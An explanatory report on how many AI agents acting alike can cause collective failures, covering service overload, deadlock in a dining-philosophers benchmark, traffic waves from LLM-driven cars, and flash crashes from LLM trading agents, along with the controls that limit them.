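Agents that make different choices can still overload a resource if they act at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one call an hour to a service that can complete 100 calls a second. If they call at random moments, a call arrives every 3.6 seconds on average and almost none have to wait. If they all call on the hour, the last call takes 10 seconds to complete. With a time limit of 5 seconds, about half of the calls would time out, and their retries would add to the load. Average utilization over the hour is about 0.3% in both cases, so an operator who looks only at hourly averages would miss the problem.

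Unrelated agents can end up acting at the same time for several reasons. People tend to schedule tasks for round times, such as the start of an hour. If a provider resets every customer's quota at midnight, agents that have used theirs up can all resume then. Agents that wait for an outage to end may also return together, and a news item can reach thousands of trading agents at once, which can move prices as well as overload servers. Automation started 36% of tasks in Zheng and colleagues' traffic data, which suggests that schedules already matter, but the data don't show how often unrelated agents run at the same time.

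*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested the effect of timing with a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can eat, and the group deadlocks. When the agents acted simultaneously, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs and GPT-5.2 groups in 25%, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. None of these groups deadlocked when the agents took turns.

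Taking turns did not help every model. Groups of Claude Opus 4.5 agents still failed in 60% of runs, mainly because the agents kept waiting. Simultaneous action worked for Gemini agents if the prompt told them to sometimes wait a turn or two before picking up a fork, or if they exchanged three rounds of messages first. A single round made almost no difference, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and could not adjust them.

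The share of runs that deadlocked fell from 90% with five Gemini agents to 10% with ten. In a typical deadlock, every agent at the table holds exactly one fork, which is less likely in a larger group. By contrast, a group can overload a server with limited capacity even if many of its members don't use it.

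## How small speed changes grow into traffic jams

A group of agents can also fail because each one reacts a little late to the one in front. On a busy road, one driver's brief slowdown can grow as it passes from car to car, until traffic stops. Researchers have measured this with human drivers and with automated cars, and a 2026 study simulated it with a language model choosing the cars' target speeds.

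### Why flow peaks and then falls

Density, k, is the number of cars per kilometer of road, and flow, q, is the number that pass a point per hour. If cars travel at an average speed v, then q = kv.

Suppose each car takes up 8 meters at a standstill, including a little space in front. Drivers also keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, so at 10 meters a second they leave another 15 meters. Nobody drives faster than 28 meters a second, or about 100 km/h. If the cars are evenly spaced, the flow is as follows:

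| Cars per km | Distance from car to car | Speed | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 m | 101 km/h | 1,010 |
| 20 | 50 m | 101 km/h | 2,020 |
| 40 | 25 m | 41 km/h | 1,630 |
| 80 | 12.5 m | 11 km/h | 860 |

Up to 20 cars per kilometer, everyone can drive at full speed, so more cars mean more flow. Beyond that, traffic slows so much that adding cars reduces the flow. A flow of 1,000 cars an hour can therefore mean 10 cars per kilometer at 100 km/h or 73 at 14 km/h, and a roadside counter can't distinguish the two unless it also measures speed.

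Traffic on real roads follows a curve of this shape. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) shows a month of data from Japan's Tomei expressway, where flow rose steadily with density up to about 25 cars per kilometer. At higher densities, flow tended to fall and the measurements scattered widely, because some were taken in a jam and others in the faster traffic between jams.

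The Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model, from the 1950s, uses this curve to predict how a jam moves. It starts from a conservation law. On a stretch without ramps, the number of cars changes only by the difference between those that enter and those that leave:

∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0.

The model then assumes that flow depends only on the local density. No cars can pile up at the boundary between two kinds of traffic, so the boundary has to move at a speed of

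(q₂ − q₁)/(k₂ − k₁).

If traffic from the first row of the table runs into a jam like that in the last row, the boundary between them moves at (860 − 1,010)/(80 − 10), or about −2 km/h, so the back of the jam moves toward the approaching cars. Within congested traffic, a small change in density travels at a speed given by the slope of the curve, here 19 km/h backward.

However, a small disturbance in this model moves without growing, because drivers instantly match their speed to the density. The model also has a single curve, whereas real traffic often flows less well after a jam has formed, a loss traffic engineers call the capacity drop. Suppose a road can carry 2,000 cars an hour before a jam, but only 1,800 an hour can leave the jam. If 1,900 cars arrive each hour, traffic flows freely until something causes a jam. The jam is a metastable failure, because the queue then grows by 100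 cars an hour and shrinks only when arrivals fall below 1,800.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, recorded a loss of this kind with 22 cars on a 260-meter ring. When a stop-and-go wave formed, flow fell from 2,160 to 1,755 cars an hour (18.8%), although the number of cars stayed the same. Flow did not fall in their two other experiments, perhaps because the waves formed sooner, so the cars' start from a standstill lowered the average flow before the wave more.

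### How a slowdown grows from car to car

The optimal-velocity model adds the driver's delay. Each driver aims for a speed V(h) that depends on the distance h to the car ahead, and approaches it at rate a:

dv/dt = a[V(h) − v].

If a is 2 per second, the response time 1/a is half a second. When the car ahead slows down, the gap shrinks before the driver behind has slowed much. By the time the two speeds match, the gap is too short for that speed, so the driver has to slow further than the car ahead did. The next driver then faces a larger slowdown.

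To see when this happens, suppose the speed of the car ahead varies slightly and regularly, with angular frequency ω, and let s be the slope of V at the current distance. The size of the follower's variation, divided by that of the car ahead, is G, where

G² = (as)² / [(as − ω²)² + a²ω²].

The denominator minus the numerator equals ω²(ω² + a² − 2as). If s is greater than a/2, this difference is negative for slow enough variations, so G is above 1 and those variations grow. If s is below a/2, every variation shrinks.

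With a = 2, the threshold is a slope of 1 per second. The table compares a slope on each side of it for a variation that repeats every 10 seconds:

| Slope of V | Change from one car to the next | Size after 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 per second | +1.4% | 4 times the original |
| 0.8 per second | −8% | 0.02% of the original |

At a slope of 1.2, a change in speed too small to notice can grow into a jam if the line of cars is long enough. The change stops growing only when the cars at the slow point are almost stationary.

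*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) expresses the same condition in terms of the time gap. If drivers keep a time gap of T seconds, the slope of V is 1/T, so waves die out only if T is at least twice the response time. The slopes of 1.2 and 0.8 correspond to time gaps of 0.83 and 1.25 seconds, which fall on either side of the 1-second threshold. A single car following a leader at constant speed is stable in both cases, because that requires only that T and the response time be positive. A test of one follower would therefore miss the difference.

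*On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) notes that speed hardly changes with the distance between cars when they are far apart or very close together, so waves tend to grow only at medium densities.

### Jams without a bottleneck

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues tested this idea with 22 cars, evenly spaced on a 230-meter circular track. They asked the drivers to keep a safe distance at about 30 km/h. The track had no bottleneck, and at first the cars moved smoothly. Small differences in speed then grew into a jam of about five cars, which moved backward around the track at roughly 20 km/h.

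Tadaki and colleagues, from the same group, looked for the density at which jams form on a 314-meter ring inside a baseball stadium. They varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 over 19 sessions. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, or 80 per kilometer, and jams formed with 28 or more, or about 90 per kilometer. With 28 to 30 cars, traffic sometimes flowed freely and sometimes jammed at the same density. The threshold is higher than on the expressway because the cars were slower. Free traffic moved at about 40 km/h on the ring and 120 km/h on the expressway, and a car at three times the speed needs about three times the distance from the car ahead.

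The threshold also depended on how people drove. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and variations in speed did not increase with density, even with 40 cars on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues left out most of that day's data when they located the threshold, so their figure of 80 to 90 cars per kilometer applies to the less cautious driving of the second day.

### Cars that a language model drives

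Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated Sugiyama's ring with AI agents as drivers. Every half second, each agent read its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and brake light, and the last five seconds of data. It then raised or lowered its target speed by up to 2 meters per second. Separate software turned the target speed into acceleration and took over when a collision was close. All the agents ran on the same language model, GLM-4-Flash, and could not communicate.

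When 22 simulated cars followed a standard formula, traffic moved steadily at 7.8 meters a second. With 22 agents, traffic broke into stop-and-go waves and the average speed fell to 5.4 meters a second. The waves moved backward at about 19 km/h, close to the speed of the jam in the experiment with human drivers.

Qi and Guan then mixed the two kinds of car and varied the density:

| Cars on the ring | Cars per km | Share of agents at which traffic broke down |
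|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | no breakdown, even at 100% |
| 14 | 60.9 | between 64% and 79% |
| 18 | 78.3 | between 33% and 50% |
| 22 | 95.7 | between 18% and 27% |

Near the threshold, chance determined whether traffic broke down. On the 22-car ring, it broke down in 3 of 10 runs with four agents, 6 of 11 with five and all 10 with six. The average speed in these mixed runs was always either above 7.88 meters a second or below 7.53, and the researchers used that gap to separate free flow from congestion.

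They also tried to produce the waves in other ways, with 22 cars each time. The standard deviation of speed measures how strongly traffic stops and starts:

| Cars on the ring | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Agents | 2.12 |
| Agents with less random output (temperature 0.1) | 1.97 |
| Conventional cars | under 0.001 |
| … with random jolts to their acceleration | 0.16 |
| … with jolts that last about half a second | 0.37 |
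| … with different following habits | under 0.001 |
| … with a half-second delay | under 0.001 |
| Cars that follow the optimal-velocity model | at most 0.035 |

Qi and Guan conclude that none of the known causes explains the waves. They propose that the waves start because agents in nearly the same situation choose different speed changes. In one case, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 meters and almost the same speed. Two agents slowed by 0.1 meters a second, while the third, which had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5. In 18% of the decision rounds they examined, at least one pair of agents in similar situations made opposite changes. These differences gradually shrink the gaps between cars until one car has to brake hard, and the braking then spreads backward. In the run they traced, the first hard braking came after 5.4 seconds.

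This would explain why denser traffic needs fewer agents to break down. On the 10-car ring, a gap can shrink by 15.5 meters before a conventional car at full speed starts to brake for the car ahead, but on the 22-car ring it can shrink by only 3 meters. The researchers used this idea to write a rough formula for the critical share, and set its one unknown value from the 22-car result. The formula gives the right answer for 10 and 18 cars. For 14 cars, it predicts that traffic would not break down even if every car were an agent, but traffic did break down with 11 agents.

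The controls are weaker evidence for a new mechanism than they appear, because they show only that particular conventional cars stay stable. The agents may follow a rule that amplifies slowdowns in the ordinary way. The researchers told them in the prompt that they did not always brake hard when the car ahead braked, and that they took about half a second to react. Late reactions make waves grow in the optimal-velocity model. The researchers calculated that the control using this model was only just past the point of instability, where waves grow slowly, so the five-minute runs may have been too short to reveal them.

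The temperature result fits this explanation too. If random differences between agents drove the waves, making the output less random should have weakened them considerably, but it reduced the standard deviation by only 7%. Small differences may start a wave whose size depends on how the agents respond to one another. Qi and Guan acknowledge that they did not run the most direct test, which would force all agents to choose the same speed change.

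The critical shares don't apply to real roads. The conventional cars kept a time gap of 0.3 seconds and stopped half a meter apart, whereas human drivers typically keep a gap of 1 to 2 seconds. Even so, these cars smoothed out disturbances at a density where Sugiyama's human drivers jammed on their own. The share of agents needed to disrupt traffic therefore depends on unusually stable neighbors, and no agents would be needed among drivers like those in the 2008 experiment.

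The length of the ring also mattered. With 27% agents, all 10 runs on the shorter ring broke down. Three more runs at that share used 44 cars on a ring twice as long, which kept the density the same. None became fully congested, although speeds varied more than in free flow. On a short ring, a wave soon returns to the cars that started it, which doesn't happen on an open road.

The study also used only one small model, prompted it in Chinese, and ran most settings only three times. Simulating five minutes of traffic took an estimated 10 to 15 hours, so the simulation did not include the model's real response time. Still, the experiment gives a clear example of agents that each consider safety but together produce a jam. It doesn't establish that language models are unusually likely to cause jams, or that another model would have the same threshold.

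### Automated cars that calm traffic

Some automated cars have the opposite effect. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, people drove around the ring until waves appeared, and then one car began to keep close to the average speed of traffic. When the car ahead sped up, it let a gap open. When that car slowed down, it used the gap to avoid braking, so the cars behind it had no slowdown to pass on.

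In the first experiment, with 21 cars, the researchers changed the automated car's target speed step by step:

| Period | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 1,827 |
| Target of 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 1,780 |
| Target of 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 1,915 |
| Target of 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 2,085 |
| Target of 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 1,952 |

At 7.5 meters a second, the car almost exactly matched the average speed of traffic. Fuel use was 42.5% lower than during the wave, and flow was 14.1% higher. With a target of 8.0 meters a second, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and had to slow down. The wave returned, and much of the benefit was lost.

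In the second experiment, a trained person produced the calming effect without automation, driving in a similar way and halving the standard deviation. In the third, the car estimated the average speed from its own recent speeds and reduced the standard deviation by 55%, but flow fell by 2.5%.

The adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, tends to make waves worse. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test in which seven such cars all amplified disturbances at every setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a slowdown of 6 miles an hour grew to 19, or about 18% per car if it grew by the same proportion at each of the seven followers. Another test measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. In the optimal-velocity model, even a 1.7-second response would require a time gap of 3.4 seconds for stability, while an international standard for these systems allows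 0.8 to 2.2. Cruise control can do better than the model because it also reacts to the speed of the car ahead, but manufacturers have favored a smooth ride over a fast response. Longer time gaps made the cars more stable.

A line of cars that amplifies some speed changes can still absorb others. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to one commercial system and found it unstable. Yet in their simulations, lines of moderate length damped some slowdowns. Testing with only one slowdown could therefore make an unstable controller look safe.

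The evidence from open highways is more limited. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) placed a controlled car in one lane of Interstate 24 near Nashville during a morning rush hour in November 2022. Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometers behind the car than ahead of it, so the standard deviation was about 29% lower. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 meters of the car, and oscillations reappeared about 600 meters behind it. The result comes from one car on one morning, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for reasons unrelated to the controller.

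Whether automated drivers cause or calm waves therefore depends on how they respond to the car ahead, and Qi and Guan tested only one way for a language model to drive. They point out that in another system, CoMAL, the model sets the parameters of a conventional controller, which then smooths its decisions, but they did not compare the two. (Automated cars can also block a road simply by stopping in it, as stalled robotaxis do, but that does not involve a growing wave.)

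### What carries over to data networks

The conservation law applies to requests and data packets as well as to cars. Throughput can also fall when a service is overloaded, as it does when a model server loses its cache. But packets have no following distance and need no time to brake, so the a/2 condition can't predict when a queue will jam.

In *Phase transition in a directed traffic flow network*, Mukherjee and Manna simulate a simple packet network as a square grid of routers. Packets enter along one side and move at random toward the opposite side, and each router forwards at most m packets per time step, in order of arrival. Traffic flows freely until the rate of new packets reaches m, the ordinary threshold where load equals capacity. Below that threshold, small disturbances do not grow into a jam the way they can on a road.

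A jam becomes possible at lower load when routers react to congestion. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes a model by Echenique and colleagues in which packets avoid routers with long queues. The network could then carry considerably more traffic before it jammed, but congestion appeared suddenly instead of gradually.

*Congestion phenomena on complex networks* (2008) gives a reason for such a jump. In its model, a congested router refuses each incoming packet with probability η. Refused packets stay where they were, so the sending router's queue also fills up and it starts refusing packets too. If free flow is possible up to a load of μ, congestion can sustain itself at any load above (1 − η)μ. With η = 0.5, the network can be either free-flowing or congested at any load between μ/2 and μ. Gridlock in a city works similarly, because a full street keeps cars from leaving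 the street behind it. This spread of congestion is one reason to limit entry to a crowded network.

Agents could face the same problem if each holds its current task until another agent accepts the result. Software that steers calls away from busy servers might also let a service carry more load but fail with less warning. These are inferences from simulated networks, and evidence from real ones is thinner. *Data Traffic Dynamics and Saturation on a Single Link* (2008) measured traffic between two computers and found a free state and a saturated state, but the transition between them was of a different kind from the one in models of road traffic. In *Phase Diagrams of Network Traffic*, Smith (2008) also questions whether a single critical packet rate can easily mark the start of congestion on a real network.

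## How trading agents can start or deepen a flash crash

Traders react to a price that their own trades move. If many of them sell at once, the price can fall far below what an asset is worth and recover soon afterwards, which is called a flash crash. AI agents can start a flash crash by all selling in response to the same news, or deepen one by selling because the price has fallen.

### When a falling price causes more selling

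Selling lowers the price because each order uses up the best offers from buyers, so the next seller has to accept less. Let κ be the price impact, the number of dollars by which each share sold lowers the price. Suppose each of N agents sells s shares for every dollar that the price falls. After a fall of $1, they sell Ns shares, which lowers the price by another Nsκ dollars. They respond to that fall as well, so the total fall in dollars is

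1 + Nsκ + (Nsκ)² + … = 1/(1 − Nsκ).

The table uses s = 5 and κ = 0.0004:

| Agents | Further fall caused by each $1 | Total fall after an initial $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| 250 | $0.50 | $2 |
| 400 | $0.80 | $5 |
| 450 | $0.90 | $10 |
| 500 | $1.00 | no limit |

With 500 or more agents, the price stops falling only when the agents run out of shares or other traders start buying. Testing one agent would not reveal this, because selling five shares lowers the price by only a fifth of a cent.

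Buyers who know what the share is worth can raise the threshold. Suppose they buy b shares in total for every dollar that the price is below that value. Net sales per dollar are then Ns − b, and the multiplier becomes

1/(1 − κ(Ns − b)).

If b is 1,000, a $1 fall grows to $1.67 with 400 agents instead of $5, and a runaway fall takes 700 agents instead of 500. But the formula holds only if the buyers react as quickly as the agents and have enough money. If the buyers are slower, the price can fall a long way before they have bought much.

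Price impact can also rise during a fall, because market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, may withdraw their offers when prices become volatile. Each sale then moves the price further. In the example without buyers, if κ doubled, the runaway would begin at 250 agents.

Sudden price falls also happen without language models. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 66 falls of more than 3% within five minutes in one type of Bitcoin futures between June 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them, the price soon regained at least half of the loss.

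### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value, and largely recovered within the hour. In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to a large investor's automated program. On a day when the market was already nervous, it sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

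High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

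Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found from transaction records that the high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell, so watching any one of them on an ordinary day would have given little warning. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offered an alternative to the regulators' account, emphasizing a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in linked markets in line with each other.

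### One false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that trade the same way. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Every description included a stock's recent prices and the agent's position of 300 shares, which it had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half also included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

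When they read the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. They sold all or nearly all of their shares each time. Without the headline, the models differed:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls if it already had a loss. It did so in 89% of cases after a 6% fall.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares. If it already had a loss, it sold in up to a third of cases.

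The models also sold in response to hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when they read a version about another company. Their responses differed for the false message that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and wrote that the message needed confirmation.

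Gemini sold in 28% of cases when given the original 2013 message, which named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. In most of the cases where it didn't sell on the original wording, it mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. Testing a model only on famous hoaxes could therefore overestimate how well it would handle a new one.

In the simulated market, a single stock with a constant value of $100 traded for an hour. Each share sold lowered the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when the price was volatile. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as an existing trading program built on language models takes. The agents bought, sold or held with the probabilities the researchers had measured, so most runs needed no further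 calls to the models.

The headline barely moved the price when no agents were present. The table shows how often the price fell by at least 5%, which the researchers counted as a flash crash:

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. Luna's agents ignored falling prices but still caused crashes, so many agents selling within a few minutes is enough to cause a crash, even without the feedback loop.

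The speed of selling explains much of the result. If nearly all of 400 agents sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell about 470 shares a second. The price then has to fall almost $6 before the value traders buy shares that fast. With 200 agents, the same calculation gives about $3, which would not count as a crash. But orders arrive unevenly and move the price more when it is volatile, so the price can briefly fall further. In separate tests, 200 agents never caused a crash when the researchers kept the price impact constant or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time in both tests.

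Other changes raised the threshold without removing it:

| Change | Crashes with fewer agents | Crashes with more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes, each at its own pace | 13% with 400 | 97% with 600 |
| DeepSeek agents have five different investor personalities | 4% with 200 | 100% with 400 |
| Market is ten times as deep | at most 24% with 2,000 | at least 96% with 3,000 |

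Using a mix of the three models hardly helped. With 200 agents, the market still crashed in 92% of runs, because all three models usually sell on this headline.

The researchers checked their shortcut of using measured probabilities by having Luna decide separately for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the shortcut.

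These numbers come from a simulation in which the stock is thinly traded and every agent owns it, so they are not estimates for a real stock. No agent can look for a second source before selling. Only the value traders buy when the price is low, and a fixed rule limits how fast they can buy. The results are better evidence that a threshold exists under these conditions than of where it lies.

### Selling because the price has fallen

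Agents can also cause a crash without any false news if they respond to falling prices by selling. Wang and Saxena had an outside trader sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6% when no agents were present. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the same sale caused a flash crash in 94% of runs. It took 800 Gemini agents to reach a similar rate, because they also bought some of the shares as the price fell. Luna agents had no effect.

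A larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. The fall grew to 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents present, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. Investors whose agents sold near the bottom did worse than if they had held their shares. With 400 agents, they ended 6.9% behind an investor who held.

Faster decisions made the crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every two minutes instead of every four, the price fell by 24.6%, and when they decided every minute, it fell by 35.9%. Quicker agents sell sooner as the price falls, when value traders have bought less. A developer who speeds up a trading agent may improve the agent's results but make the market less stable.

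A small change to the prompt can create the loop. Luna's agents ignored price changes in the original setup. The researchers then gave them five investor personalities, including a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones. With 400 such agents, the smaller outside sale caused a flash crash in every run.

These thresholds are less certain than those for the headline because the researchers had only nine answers from each model for each market state, and the models rarely sold on price alone. When they resampled those answers to see how much chance mattered, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. For 800 Gemini agents, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

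### Pauses, halts and stop-loss orders

US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds, trading paused for five minutes.

The false headline did not trigger a trading pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the gap between them stayed too small to trigger one. The pause helped after the larger outside sale but did not fully offset the agents' effect.

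The researchers also tested two controls that act on the agents and work without calling a language model. One freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast within a minute. The other, a loss limit, stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | False headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
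|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit works less well after the headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything. The freeze works in all three cases because it blocks most of the orders that would have followed the first sharp fall.

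In a crowd of agents, a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price reaches a set level, adds to the selling, while a loss limit ends it, although an investor might regard the two as similar protection. With the stop-loss level set at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led the share price to fall by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own levels, and they sold too. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, and selling all of them at once would lower the price by $48 even at the normal price impact.

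The freeze sometimes stops trading unnecessarily, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

The simulation also tested whether a halt would trap investors in a stock after genuinely bad news, represented by an 8% drop in the stock's true value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price a further 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. However, the simulated price always tends to return to the true value, which favors waiting. In a real market, a halted investor cannot know where the price will settle.

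Checking the news can prevent a crash caused by a false headline, but it has no effect on the price loop. When agents ignored any headline without a second source, the false headline did no harm. But the check has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in at least 88% of runs.

### Good and bad information

Agents that think alike can also improve a market, as long as their beliefs are correct. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The larger the share of language models, the more closely the price followed the true value.

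When every trader was a language model, the price differed from the asset's value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini and $2.10 with Sonnet, although Sonnet scores higher on general tests. Gemini placed larger orders for the same gap, so it closed the gap faster.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward the true value, whereas all of its orders did when the comments were generic and pointed in different directions.

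This is strong evidence that shared misinformation can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the test was severe. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the effect may come from following instructions. Each setting had only three runs. The study can't be used to locate a threshold in the number of agents, because its price formula divides the total order by the number of traders, so a thousand agents that all sell move the price no more than ten would.

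Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models traded more alike. In their 64 trading scenarios, they compared 21 pairs of models after removing each model's response to the gap between price and value. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, strongly predicted how closely the two models' remaining choices were correlated. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore diversify a market less than it seems to.

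Adding models soon stops helping much, because the shared part of these choices does not average out. The variance of a single model's remaining choices was 0.021. Averaging over ten models would reduce it to about 0.011, and adding more could not bring it below 0.010.

The link with capability is suggestive, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent. The choices left after removing the price gap also include reactions to price trends and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible. More capable models might agree because they read those details more consistently, not because they make the same mistakes. The market simulations don't distinguish between these explanations either, since each used a single kind of language model.

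### Evidence that language models herd less than people

In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with four language models and averaging the results. Each trader received a private signal about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The signal was right 70% of the time, and traders could also see earlier trades. Traders herd if they ignore their own signal and copy the others.

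In the two main versions of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for people. They traded in one direction regardless of their signal in at most about 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

The models' explanations suggest that they herded less partly because they overlooked useful information. One agent received a bad signal and calculated an expected value of 30, so it bought at a price of 15.52. But the price had fallen because other traders had sold, presumably on bad signals of their own. If the agent had taken those trades into account, it would have calculated a much lower value.

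The models herded more when the prompt told them when herding would be profitable. In the version where herding can be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions with this prompt, although herding would have been the best choice in 82%. Financial firms would probably tune their agents for profit in a similar way, so results for untuned models may not apply to the agents they use.

Hansen and Lee also found a weakness unrelated to copying. When red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, the models traded in the wrong direction in about a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for this result by getting every decision wrong. Many copies of one model could therefore make the same mistake at once without seeing one another's trades.

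*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found calmer behavior among language models, which generally traded close to the asset's true value in its experimental markets, while people produced large price bubbles.

These experiments are compatible with Wang and Saxena's simulation because they test different risks. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private signal and tested whether traders would abandon it. In the simulated crash, nearly all agents read the same headline, so they could sell together without copying anyone. Replacing people with language models could therefore reduce bubbles driven by imitation but increase the risk of a sudden fall after shared news.

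Markets may also lack a sharp threshold. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, simulated traders with fixed rules, some of whom had bought with borrowed money and had to sell if their losses grew too large. Let L be the value of a trader's holdings divided by the trader's own money, and m the smallest share of the holdings that the trader's own money must cover. The first forced sale comes after a price fall of

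(1/L − m)/(1 − m).

With leverage of L = 8, a 2.8% fall in price is enough to trigger forced sales if the maintenance margin m is 10%, and a 7.9% fall is enough if m is 5%. These sales lower the price further and can force other traders to sell, as in the loop described earlier.

When the other traders in the simulation placed orders around the asset's true value, no forced sales occurred, even with L = 8. When they placed orders around the current price instead, forced sales continued throughout the run, and one side of the market had no orders 66% of the time. Between these extremes, the probability of a crisis rose gradually. Traders who know the true value may therefore matter more than the amount of borrowing, and a market can become dangerous without an obvious tipping point. Even in Wang and Saxena's results, the risk rose over a range from about 100 to 300 agents.

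### How much agents trade, and what regulators have done

There is no published figure for the share of trading done by AI agents. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading at the US broker Robinhood by September 2026. In their simulation of a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents, equal to 1% of that number, were enough to cause a crash in every run. But the simulated agents all held one stock and made decisions as if they ran on the same model, while the Robinhood accounts may hold many stocks and trade at different times.

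Professional firms appear more cautious. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

The Bank of England has been the most active regulator on this subject. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told the committee it was running simulations and would focus its tests on herding. The Bank of England is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* describes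 the work, which was still under way in June 2026.

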